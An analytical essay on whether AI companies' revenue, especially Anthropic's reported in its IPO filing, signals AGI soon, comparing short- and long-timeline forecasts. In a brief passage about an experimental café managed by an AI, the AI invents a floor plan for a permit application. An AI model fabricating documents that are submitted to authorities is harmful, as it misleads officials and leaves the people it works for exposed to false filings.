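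In the third quarter of 2026, Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of users with Claude Code cost about 20 times as much, according to 极客公园, or less than $1,500 a month. That is still below the $2,000 a month that OpenAI had planned to charge for its cheapest agents.

Evans wrote that companies were willing to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per programmer. Some may be, especially those that buy directly through the API, but such sums must be rare among Claude Enterprise users.

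Low prices don't prove that the agents are weak, because competition can push a price far below the value of the work. But Anthropic still reports this spending per human user. It also calls the agents "Virtual Collaborators", which describes systems that work alongside people (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). By contrast, a drop-in remote worker would do the job without an employee at the keyboard.

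### Has the spending spread beyond software?

Anthropic's main product for other office work is Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files, operates applications and completes multi-step tasks. Anthropic released a preview in January 2026 and began merging Cowork with the ordinary Claude app in September. In its prospectus, the company reports that Cowork's early adoption outpaced Claude Code's. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Anthropic had far more customers when it launched Cowork, and adoption doesn't measure spending. The average of less than $75 a month suggests that most office workers still use Claude lightly.

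People also use Claude Code for work other than programming. Researchers at Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. Users moved towards running code, analysing data and writing documents that contain no code. Claude Code's revenue therefore slightly overstates how much customers pay for programming.

Large companies still spend little on AI. Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that these payments made up less than 0.1% of those customers' expenses in the third quarter. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that many of the more technologically advanced Fortune 500 companies spend well under $2,000 a year per employee on AI, and that most of the larger spending is in engineering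 and data science. It expects spending to grow quickly in cybersecurity next, and then in office work.

Anthropic's prospectus cites more than $40 trillion a year in economic value from knowledge workers. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this is not the same as the revenue available to AI companies. A run rate of $100 billion would equal 0.25% of $40 trillion, so revenue has plenty of room to grow if agents become useful in more occupations.

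### Many customers, perhaps for one use

Anthropic depends less on a few customers than it used to. Its two largest customers supplied 24% of revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest supplied about 25%, and no single customer reached 10%. The top five's share fell from nearly 30% in the first half of 2026 to 21% in the third quarter, based on Sacra's figure of 79% for all other customers that quarter.

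More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the count includes some individual professionals as well as organizations. These customers supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue for the year, an average of about $2.2 million each. Nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year, and 250 pay at least $10 million.

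Having many customers makes Anthropic's revenue safer, but it doesn't show that AI is useful in many occupations. Banks, retailers and software companies all employ programmers, and thousands of these companies could be buying the same coding agent.

Most of the growth came from existing customers who bought more. Excluding individual subscribers, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, while its total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold. Like total revenue, this figure doesn't show how much of the growth came from better models and how much from diffusion, which here means wider use within each company.

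Much of this spending could also fall quickly. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver, equal to about ten weeks of sales at the time.

Coding agents have cost some customers more than they planned. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget by the spring, and its chief operating officer said it wasn't always easy to link the spending to specific gains. Evans reports that other companies were also limiting their spending, although Salesforce raised its budget tenfold. Anthropic's later growth suggests that customers on the whole kept buying, but part of the spring surge may have come from experimentation.

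### Why does the mix matter?

AGI would have to do virtually all cognitive work, so $100 billion in revenue from one occupation is weaker evidence of AGI than $100 billion from many. Programming also suits AI unusually well. A computer can run a program and test whether it works, which helps an agent correct its mistakes and gives developers a clear signal for training. A legal strategy or a sales plan is much harder to check, so success in software may not carry over to other kinds of work.

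Anthropic could pass $100 billion around the end of 2026, about half a year before FutureSearch's date, with little revenue from most of the agents in FutureSearch's plan. That would mean AI can earn $100 billion while being less general than FutureSearch assumed, so reaching that figure would be weaker support for *AI 2027* than it seemed in 2025. Much also depends on whether coding is the first of several markets to grow this quickly or the only one.

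The narrow revenue mix counts only a little against short timelines, because those scenarios need AI to automate coding and AI research before most other work. The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder, when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. A company could reach that milestone without selling AI for other work, such as accounting. In these scenarios, AI systems help build better ones, which then learn other jobs much faster.

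Anthropic seems to be planning for something similar. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the business plan in the prospectus as centered on "closing the loop", meaning using AI to improve AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Coding revenue is only indirect evidence of progress towards that goal, because most customers pay for help with ordinary software. Anthropic earns nothing when its own researchers use Claude to build its next model, which is the use that matters most in these scenarios.

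## What revenue would AGI within a few years require?

If a company built AGI in 2027 or 2028, its revenue at the time might be fairly ordinary for a large technology firm. Revenue and investors' money together would only have to cover the computing power needed to build AGI. AGI should then produce enormous revenue, but that revenue might not appear until some time after AGI is built.

### Paying for the computing power

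If Anthropic's spending on computing keeps growing 4x a year from its rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, by around April 2027 it will reach the $100 billion that OpenBrain spends that year.

In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $1.71 for each dollar it spent on computing. If spending grows 4x a year and revenue grows at its August to October rate of 2.4x a year, spending will overtake revenue around September 2027, when both will be roughly $170 billion a year. If revenue triples each year instead, that will happen in mid-2028, at about $525 billion a year. So Anthropic can probably afford the scenario's computing bill for 2027, but the bill will be four times as high if AGI takes one more year of growth at this pace.

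The revenue floor is also less strict than it sounds, because companies can fund AI development from other sources. OpenAI covers its losses with investors' money, and Google could pay for a very large AI project out of its advertising business. The floor matters most to a company that has no other business and whose investors are no longer willing to cover its losses.

Epoch AI's GATE, a model of AI investment and automation, shows why the spending has to come first. As AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it, GATE starts with an estimate, anchored to the human brain, of the computing power needed to train AGI. It splits AI research and development into many tasks and assumes that AI can do more of them with more "effective compute", which is the computing power used for training multiplied by software efficiency. As AI takes over more tasks, the software improves faster,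 which raises effective compute further.

In a model like this, someone has to buy computing power before the automation it enables can earn anything. How long they wait depends partly on the gap between the effective compute AI needs to do 20% of the tasks and the amount it needs to do all of them. If the gap is wide, companies can sell partial automation for years and spend the proceeds on more chips, but if it is narrow, they have to make most of the investment before most of the income arrives.

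With GATE's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. A similar model by the researcher Tom Davidson originally gave 2040, but the AI Futures Project reports that newer data on computing power and algorithms moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The dates from these models therefore depend heavily on their inputs.

### Why the money may arrive late

In the scenario, OpenBrain mostly uses its best AI to build better AI instead of renting it to customers. Dean projects that internal research, including generating training data, will use 30% of OpenBrain's computing power in 2026 and 63% in the last quarter of 2027. The share for research experiments alone rises from 6% to 35%. Running the AI researchers never takes more than about 6%, because extra ones would only sit idle until experiments finished.

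In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in a year when it earns $140 billion, less than Amazon's cloud business now earns. Its first big milestone, an AI that can do all of the company's programming, comes in March 2027, when its run rate would be $60 billion to $70 billion. Anthropic had passed that run rate by the end of September 2026 without reaching the milestone, so the scenario set the revenue for that milestone too low.

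A company can't put off revenue for long, though, because it still has to pay for the chips. The $146.6 billion that Anthropic had available at the end of September would cover more than three years of computing at the current rate, but less than one year at $170 billion a year. A lab that took most of its chips away from customers would soon need much higher prices or investors willing to fund it largely on trust. The delay could plausibly last several months to a year, but probably not five years.

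### Larsen's argument from tenfold growth

Thomas Larsen, another of the scenario's authors, offered a simple argument for short timelines in early 2026. It uses revenue as the symptom:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years and reached about $10 billion at the end of 2025. Perhaps it will keep growing at that rate.
2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will have revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
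3. So AGI will arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic reaches $100 billion, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

Under Larsen's test, AI counts as AGI once AI research would slow down more without the AIs than without the humans. This test is narrower than requiring expert ability at virtually all cognitive work.

Larsen doubted the first premise, thinking growth would probably slow, but could imagine it continuing until AGI. The second premise seemed more solid to Larsen than other ways of estimating when AGI will arrive, because revenue reflects what AI does in the world. It is very hard to say which test score or amount of training corresponds to AGI.

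Larsen set the lower end of the revenue range at $100 billion because AGI in 2026 seemed unlikely, so the early end of the forecast rests on a belief about dates rather than on revenue. For the upper end, Larsen reasoned that if one company earned a tenth of the world's output, the whole AI industry would probably earn at least half, and AI that valuable would probably be AGI.

The step from one company earning a tenth of the world's output to the industry earning half of it looks too large. Anthropic now has well over a third of the industry's revenue. If the leading company had the same share when its revenue reached $10 trillion, the industry would earn less than $30 trillion, or a little over a quarter of the world's output. That would still be an extraordinary amount, but AI that does some jobs very well and others badly could more plausibly earn a quarter than a half.

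### Is the argument circular?

Critics objected that Anthropic's revenue could only reach $10 trillion if the company built AGI. Anyone who extrapolates its revenue that far is therefore already assuming AGI, and can't use the projection as separate evidence for it. Rapid growth over a short period also doesn't show that the growth will continue. Someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away will reply that the revenue trend is going to break.

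Defenders answered that we know puppies stop growing because every earlier puppy did. They said AI could in principle do everything that people do in the economy, so there is no equally obvious limit to its revenue. They also said that the argument is about speed. Without the word "AGI", their claim is that at the current growth rate Claude will take over a large part of the economy within a few years.

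The critics are right that the trend doesn't add much for someone who already has a firm view. Anthropic grew from $87 million to $81 billion without AGI, and that history can't show whether growth would continue past the point where only AGI could sustain it. But people with long timelines have to predict that growth will slow a great deal, and fairly soon, because they can't treat tenfold growth as normal and also expect AGI in the 2040s. The August to October growth rate fits that prediction, although three months is a short period.

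### Is $100 billion far too low?

Another objection was that ordinary companies that are not close to building AGI have yearly revenue far above $100 billion. Walmart's is about $700 billion and Toyota's is about $330 billion. The world's output is also about 1,000 times larger than $100 billion. One critic thought the range should start at $1 trillion and found a figure closer to $10 trillion more convincing.

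Walmart is an imperfect comparison because it mostly resells other companies' products and grows by winning a larger share of existing spending. An AI company that reached $700 billion in revenue within a few years would be selling something that hardly existed before.

Still, the critics were right about the bottom of Larsen's range, which is no longer a useful sign of AGI because Anthropic is nearing $100 billion in revenue mostly from coding. If AGI instead requires revenue of $1 trillion to $10 trillion, growth of tenfold a year from October's $81 billion would put it between December 2027 and December 2028. Growth of 2.4x a year would put it between September 2029 and spring 2032.

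One participant in the discussion thought a company could earn $10 trillion without AGI, since the world already spends very large sums on engineers, doctors and lawyers. AI that was excellent at some professions and poor at the rest might earn that much after spreading through the economy for a decade. A defender of Larsen's argument agreed, and suggested limiting the claim to the next few years. The defender argued that there wouldn't be time by 2029 to build products around slightly better versions of today's AI and reorganize every industry to use them, so a company that reached $10 trillion by then would have to be selling something close to a drop-in replacement for professionals.

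No single amount of revenue marks the arrival of AGI, because the date matters too. Revenue of $10 trillion in 2029 would be much stronger evidence of AGI than the same revenue in 2036.

### Revenue has to outgrow the chips

Kokotajlo objected to the first premise. Anthropic's computing power would only roughly triple in 2027, so for revenue to grow tenfold, each unit of computing power would have to bring in more than three times as much. If both grew at the same rates in 2028, each unit would earn about 11 times as much as two years earlier. Giving customers a larger share of the chips could account for only part of that increase, since a company that already gives them half can at most double their share.

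Kokotajlo thought that even tenfold growth in 2026 would require more revenue per unit of computing. When Anthropic's run rate tripled in three months, Kokotajlo admitted to being surprised but stood by this view. The year has mostly supported it, since Anthropic's revenue should grow more than tenfold in 2026, with about two and a half times as much revenue per dollar of computing as in 2025. Such a rise in revenue per dollar is therefore possible, but two more in a row would take it from about $1.70 to more than $10, and Anthropic has been cutting prices and has a strong competitor.

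Anthropic could also get more chips than the trend implies by renting them from rivals. On the trends of early 2026, it would have had about $1 trillion of revenue at the end of 2027, compared with $250 billion for OpenAI. If Anthropic could earn so much more from each chip, OpenAI would do better to rent out its computing power than to use it. xAI already rents an entire data centre to Anthropic. Renting would help Anthropic much more than the industry as a whole, because it moves chips between companies without adding to the total.

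### The AI Futures Project's revenue method

In its December 2025 update, the AI Futures Project did the simplest revenue extrapolation. If the leading AI company's revenue grew 4.1x a year from about $20 billion, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The project gave this some weight but didn't base its forecast on it, because revenue trends change often and nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

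In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a more careful version to their forecasting model to predict when AI will reach the Automated Coder, their milestone for the full automation of coding. They had previously relied on METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete, but nobody knows how long the tasks would have to be for an AI to qualify as an Automated Coder.

The new method links revenue to ability instead of to the calendar. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. The leading company's run rate has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, so

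future run rate = current run rate × 10^(ECI points gained / 15)

Lifland and colleagues put the best models at 161 points in August, gaining 15 points a year. At that pace, a tenfold rise in revenue per 15 points is the same as a tenfold rise per year, so past data can hardly distinguish the two versions. They differ only when progress changes speed. In the model, ability and revenue both grow more slowly if data centre construction slows down, and faster if AI starts to speed up AI research.

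Lifland and colleagues didn't expect revenue to keep growing tenfold a year, so their median estimate of current growth was 5x to 7x a year. At that rate, if ECI still rises by 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold for roughly every 18 to 21 points.

The last step is to guess the leading company's revenue when it reaches the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's guess seems to have been several hundred billion dollars. Kokotajlo found that the group's three methods gave basically the same date, and the model's overall median with Kokotajlo's settings was December 2027. If revenue grew 5x to 7x a year from $65 billion at the end of July 2026, it would reach about $600 billion to $950 billion by then. This estimate is rough, and it would be higher if growth sped up. It is about ten times the run rate at which OpenBrain reaches a similar milestone in *AI 2027*.

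### Why its authors prefer another measure

Lifland and colleagues gave more weight to the coding speedup, meaning how much faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. The simple version subtracts 1 from the speedup, so that no speedup counts as zero, and assumes the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speedup of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a speedup of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone. Rising from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The milestone would then arrive in May 2028, somewhat later than in the full model, where automation accelerates progress.

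A 20x speedup is a less arbitrary target than $600 billion in revenue, because an AI that does all the coding must, almost by definition, make coding vastly faster, while its owner could be earning almost any amount. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company gives to customers, which the method leaves out. However, companies report their revenue, while estimates of the current speedup depend heavily on what employees say about their own productivity.

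Readers of the AI Futures Project's update also objected that competition between equally good labs could hold revenue down however capable the models became, and that a lab could sell more without getting much closer to AI that works without human programmers. One reader trusted the revenue method least, saying that much of the money came from corporate trials and from computing deals that suppliers had financed. The point about supplier financing applies better to companies like Microsoft, which count the labs' spending as revenue, than to Anthropic, whose revenue comes from people using its models.

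Growth of 5x a year from the end of July would have taken Anthropic's run rate to $97 billion by the end of October, and 7x to $106 billion, but it reached only $81 billion. Over roughly the same period, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. If both figures are right, ability was improving faster while revenue growth slowed, contrary to the method's assumption. A shortage of chips could explain some of this, and so could models that Anthropic was using itself but had not yet sold, which would mean that revenue was already lagging behind ability.

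### How long until $1 trillion?

Many of these arguments turn on when a company might reach $1 trillion. Starting from the $65 billion run rate that You and Bye give for Anthropic at the end of July 2026,

years to $1 trillion = ln(1000 / 65) / ln(growth factor)

The numerator is 2.73. If revenue grows 5x a year, the denominator is 1.61, which gives 1.7 years. The last column instead starts from $81 billion at the end of October.

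| Growth per year | Years from $65 billion | Date reached | Date starting from $81 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.2 | October 2027 | December 2027 |
| 7x | 1.4 | December 2027 | February 2028 |
| 5x | 1.7 | April 2028 | May 2028 |
| 3x | 2.5 | January 2029 | February 2029 |
| 2.4x | 3.1 | September 2029 | September 2029 |
| 2x | 3.9 | July 2030 | June 2030 |

Even if a company's revenue only doubles every year, it reaches $1 trillion in 2030. So if $1 trillion were enough to indicate AGI, growth far below Anthropic's past rate would still be compatible with short timelines.

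The choice of revenue threshold matters more when growth is slower. If the true threshold is $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, revenue reaches it 1.2 years later at 7x annual growth and 3.3 years later at 2x. People who expect very fast growth can therefore leave the threshold vague, as Larsen did.

### What AGI by early 2027 would have needed

Revenue hardly features in the most detailed account of what very short timelines require. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", its term for Amodei's "country of geniuses", in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt worked out in late 2025 what would have to happen first, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

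Greenblatt compressed the path in *AI 2027*. In October 2025, AI seemed to be about where the scenario had put it in June, 27 months before the scenario reached AI as capable as Anthropic described. Only 17 months remained until March 2027, so the same progress had to happen in about 60% of the time. Greenblatt also assumed that progress would accelerate along the way. The speedups in the table are for research engineers at the leading company.

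| Date | Speedup | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | the starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3x | most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5x | most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | – | "powerful AI" |

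Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance. If METR's trend held, AI would be able to complete 16-hour tasks with a 50% success rate by the end of 2026, which is very far from automating all research engineering. Greenblatt also expected AI to be slow to learn a long tail of skills, and thought a year or more could easily pass between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI.

In the same essay, Greenblatt predicted that AI company revenue would be around $100 billion a year by the start of May 2027, but that powerful AI would almost certainly not have arrived by then. OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed that revenue level by August 2026.

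Estimates differ on whether AI ability has kept to the compressed path. In an Anthropic survey from April 2026, employees' estimates of their coding speedup averaged 4x, which would be ahead of the path. But Lifland and colleagues also cite a private estimate by Greenblatt of only 1.7x for all AI research labour, including coding. The measures differ, but that looks well short of the almost 3x speedup for research engineers that the path required by June.

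The METR estimate from autumn 2026 is harder to dismiss. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implies AI has made overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had written that making engineers 10 times faster might speed up progress by only about that much. If so, Anthropic would be past the 5x engineering speedup that the path required for September. The calculation combines two rough estimates, so it can't show that AGI is months away, but it does suggest that the speed of research inside the labs is worth watching more closely than their sales.

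## What do longer timelines predict about revenue?

Long timelines are compatible with very high AI revenue. Some people who think AGI is a decade or more away expect revenue growth to slow soon. The reasoning of others implies that the industry will earn about $2 trillion a year by the end of 2030, with AGI still more than ten years off.

### Earning trillions without AGI

Internet companies already earn trillions of dollars a year without AGI. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025), a former Epoch AI researcher, puts their worldwide revenue at $800 billion in 2000 and below $10 trillion today. Erdil also estimates that people whose jobs can be done from home earn about $20 trillion a year. If employers spent 5% of that sum on AI tools, the AI industry would earn $1 trillion a year while people still held all the jobs.

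AI can also be worth a lot in one job and nearly useless in another. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm that an AI manages as an experiment. The AI supervised two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, which the café can't cook. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. On a new test built from month-long stretches of office work, the best model met all of a task's requirements only about 3% of the time. By then, Anthropic's revenue run rate had reached $47 billion, much of it from programmers.

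Some investors were planning for this combination before the surge. In late 2025, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital expected AGI to arrive in the 2030s at the earliest, but expected no delay in AI adoption.

### Stacked S-curves and an early slowdown

The gloomiest view of revenue is that coding agents gave AI companies one large burst of growth, which is now ending. It relies on the S-curve, the usual path of sales for a new product. On the standard (logistic) version,

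growth rate = k × (1 − R/K)

where R is current revenue, K is the revenue at which the market is full, and k is the growth rate at the very beginning. (Growth rates here are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factor.) A product that starts out growing tenfold a year is down to 3.2x by the time it reaches half its eventual revenue, and to 1.6x at 80%. Growth therefore slows long before the market is full.

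You and Bye point out that growth over longer periods is often a series of stacked S-curves, in which a new product takes off as the last one levels off. OpenAI earned only about $28 million in 2022, when its GPT-3 model was a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 took it to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to 3x in 2024. Coding agents started another period of rapid growth at the end of 2025.

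If no further climb follows, You and Bye would expect growth to fall from 3x a year to 2x, then 1.5x, and then the 1.2x to 1.3x of a mature technology company. They don't date these steps, but if each lasts a year, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would grow from $105 billion in August 2026 to about $1.2 trillion in August 2030. If growth drops straight to 2x, it would reach about $490 billion by the same date. So even after an early slowdown, the two companies would probably have several times their current revenue.

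Financial analysts' forecasts were lower still. In May 2026, sceptics of rapid growth were citing an HSBC analyst's projection that Anthropic's revenue would be $241 billion in 2030. Reaching that from October's run rate would require growth of only about 1.35x a year.

Anthropic's slowdown between August and October is consistent with a burst of growth ending. If its revenue were following a single S-curve that began at tenfold growth, a pace of 2.4x would mean it had reached about three-fifths of a maximum of roughly $120 billion a year. But growth on a single S-curve can only slow down, and Anthropic's sped up sharply in early 2026, so at least one new curve has already started.

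The slowdown may also come mainly from the labs' own choices rather than from customers. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, noted that the revenue Anthropic adds each month had levelled off while its computing power kept growing. He concluded that the labs were giving more of their new chips to research. They were also holding back their best models, which limits what they can charge.

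Estimates for the whole industry showed no slowdown in revenue growth up to June. In *Azeem Azhar on Where AI Value Will Accrue*, Azhar, the founder of Exponential View, estimates revenue at $110 billion over the previous twelve months and $175 billion annualized in June. By the conversion formula for run rates, these figures imply growth of about 2.8x a year. Azhar says growth was roughly as fast as in December 2025, which surprised Exponential View's analysts.

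You and Bye read 2026 the opposite way, with each new ability starting a new growth curve. Agents that can take on large projects, or do office work outside programming, would start the next ones. Growth would stay fast until AI ran out of such abilities to gain, and nobody knows how many are left. Wiblin notes that outsiders still can't tell how much training on programming improves AI at work that is harder to check. If it helps little, AI could become superhuman at programming and remain mediocre at running a café.

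### Progress or diffusion?

Whether revenue growth is evidence about AGI depends on its cause. Growth from more people adopting existing models fades after a few years, when few new users are left, but improvements in the models can keep creating new uses for as long as they continue.

You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if all models stopped improving tomorrow. They also argue that if the two labs' revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and models improve quickly until then, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops that month. Revenue would then more than triple without AI getting any closer to AGI, and a revenue chart could look much the same as if models were still improving.

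Researchers disagree about how much current models could earn this way. Two Anthropic researchers told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even if progress stalled completely, companies would collect enough data on office jobs to automate them within about five years. Patel disagreed in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimating that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. That still leaves plenty of room for revenue, since a tenth of Erdil's $20 trillion in wages would be $2 trillion.

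Better models and diffusion have both contributed to revenue growth, and they reinforce each other. A better coding agent gives a company a reason to buy, and its use then spreads from team to team for months. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argues that people who prefer clear trends to speculation can no longer assume that caution favours long timelines. A critic replied that a trend is no guide to the future without an explanation of its cause. The critic is right that the cause matters, since a trend driven by diffusion would stop well short of AGI. But anyone who predicts that growth will end must also explain what would cause it to end.

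### Twenty years of growth

Erdil expects AI revenue to grow for decades before AI can do all remote work, a milestone close to AGI. Erdil first estimates the revenue AI would earn at that point. Labour receives about 60% of US economic output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, which comes to $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the equivalent world figure is about $30 trillion. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer remote jobs.

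Erdil then extrapolates Nvidia's revenue to that level, because Nvidia publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to both the labs and the large technology companies. At a constant growth rate, the revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil puts the chance of full automation within ten years at only about 30%, because fast growth rarely lasts. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

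In Erdil's preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. If the first takes nine months, seven doublings take almost 20 years, which matches Erdil's median. The 30% is a judgement, but growth rates at fast-growing software companies usually fall by more, a third to a half with each doubling, according to data from the investor ICONIQ.

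This forecast still predicts strong revenue growth. Erdil gives no figures for AI companies in 2027 or 2030, but we can apply the same rule to the industry's revenue of roughly $200 billion a year in August 2026. If the next doubling takes nine months, annual revenue would reach about $590 billion by the end of 2027 and $2.2 trillion by the end of 2030, but it wouldn't reach $20 trillion until around 2044.

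That date is barely earlier than Erdil's original one, even though AI revenue has grown greatly since April 2025. One very fast year does little to refute such a forecast, because the slowdown can always start from the new level. Several consecutive doublings, each taking no longer than the one before, would be much harder to reconcile with it. Nvidia's recent yearly doublings are faster than a rule of steady slowing suggests, but there have been only a few.

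The weakest part of the argument is the $20 trillion figure, which holds only if customers pay as much for AI as they now pay people. In a Redwood Research analysis of METR's programming tasks, cited by Wiblin, AI completed the tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. If competition pushed prices down to that level everywhere, AI could do all remote work for about $600 billion a year. Erdil expects AI's cost advantage to shrink on harder work, as it has from arithmetic to translation to research, but in Redwood's analysis the figure stayed near 3% as the tasks got longer. So full automation could arrive at almost any revenue above several hundred billion dollars.

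Erdil also doubts that AI could cause a sudden acceleration by automating AI research. Erdil argues that this research is messy, won't be much easier to automate than other jobs, and needs computing power and data as well as thought. Erdil gives about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for at least a few months without a large increase in computing power. This is the main disagreement with *AI 2027*, in which that acceleration leads from ordinary revenue to superintelligence.

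A more specific prediction, about revenue per chip, seems to have held for the industry on average but not for Anthropic, the leading company. In early 2025, Erdil calculated that the industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent chip, no more than when ChatGPT came out, and expected no dramatic increase before AI automates the whole economy. Wiblin reports that the share of revenue Anthropic kept after paying for the computing that serves customers rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, so each dollar of that computing brought in roughly twice as much revenue as before. Across the industry, however, $175 billion in revenue spread over some 32 million chips in mid-2026 is only about $5,500 per chip.

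Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu still expect AI to be valuable. They founded a company, Mechanize, to automate all work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, they expect the economy to double every year once AI can do all work.

### Slow institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that institutions take a long time to adapt to a powerful technology, however quickly it improves. A company can buy access to a better model in an afternoon, but it needs far longer to decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes, how staff will check its work and which jobs to reorganize around it.

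Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that a technology's effects depend on how people use it, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. For example, AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened when the guide was written.

If institutions adopt AI slowly, revenue should grow fairly steadily over a long period, because they will start buying at different times, and a better model shouldn't cause a sudden jump. This doesn't tell us how high revenue should be. Early 2026 doesn't fit the pattern well, because Anthropic's run rate more than tripled within months of an improvement in coding agents. Coding may be an exception, since a programmer can start using an agent without waiting for the rest of the company to change. Spending outside software teams looks much more like slow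 adoption.

*Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) describes scenarios that Anthropic takes seriously. In one, AI matters about as much as the internet and the gains arrive gradually. In another, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, but employers don't yet use it for all of that work.

### Missing abilities

Dwarkesh Patel also has fairly long timelines but, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), calls it "cope" to blame low revenue on slow adoption. Patel later told Amodei that an AI with human abilities would be easier to take on than a new employee. Companies risk choosing badly when they hire a stranger, but they could copy an AI that had already proved itself. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so customers would gladly spend trillions on such an AI. Patel thinks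 the labs earn far less because their models can't do the work.

Patel put the shortfall at four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, but it was closer to three orders. At the end of 2025, wages of $30 trillion were about 1,000 times the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which was $30 billion. By the end of October 2026, the ratio had fallen to about 230. If low revenue showed that models lacked important abilities, the rise in revenue should count as evidence that they are gaining some.

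Patel says the main ability AI lacks is continual learning, the way people get better at a job by doing it. Patel compares training current AI to teaching the saxophone by having each student try once, fail, and leave written notes for the next. No notes would let a beginner play well on the first attempt. Most jobs involve many small skills specific to one workplace, such as recognizing a certain kind of cell on slides prepared by one laboratory, and a separate training run for each skill would cost more than it was worth. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

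Ryan Greenblatt replied that on many useful tasks, including programming, something other than a lack of continual learning was holding AI back. Greenblatt also thought that existing training methods could work like human learning if models became better at judging their own work and learned more from each attempt. An *AI 2027* co-author agreed with much of the essay but expected automated research to bring forward discoveries that would otherwise arrive in 2032. Greenblatt's point about programming has since gained some support, as Wiblin observes that coding agents became good enough for significant projects with no visible progress on continual learning.

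In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August, after the surge, Patel (2026) still maintains the main argument that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people if it has to rely on notes from one session to the next. Patel also expects continual learning to make the labs much more profitable. Customers would put up with higher prices because changing supplier would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new intern. On this view, revenue should jump when continual learning arrives, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that even a far better AI would spread slowly.

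In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI models would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, without having automated all knowledge work. In his later interview with Dylan Patel, he still considered AI far from able to do a complete white-collar job, but raised the possibility of the top labs together earning $1 trillion in 2027. Dylan Patel expected hundreds of billions.

### Who underestimated 2025 and 2026?

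Few people with long timelines predict revenue for specific years. The table lists the available figures, in billions of dollars a year. Figures marked "derived" come from applying a stated rule to August 2026 revenue.

| View | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early slowdown, OpenAI and Anthropic in August (derived from You and Bye) | 105 (actual) | 210 to 315 | 490 to 1,200 |
| Gradual slowdown, whole industry in December (derived from Erdil) | 270 | 590 | 2,200 |
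| Slow institutions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | none found | none found | none found |
| Missing abilities, AI labs (Patel, December 2025) | none found | none found | hundreds |

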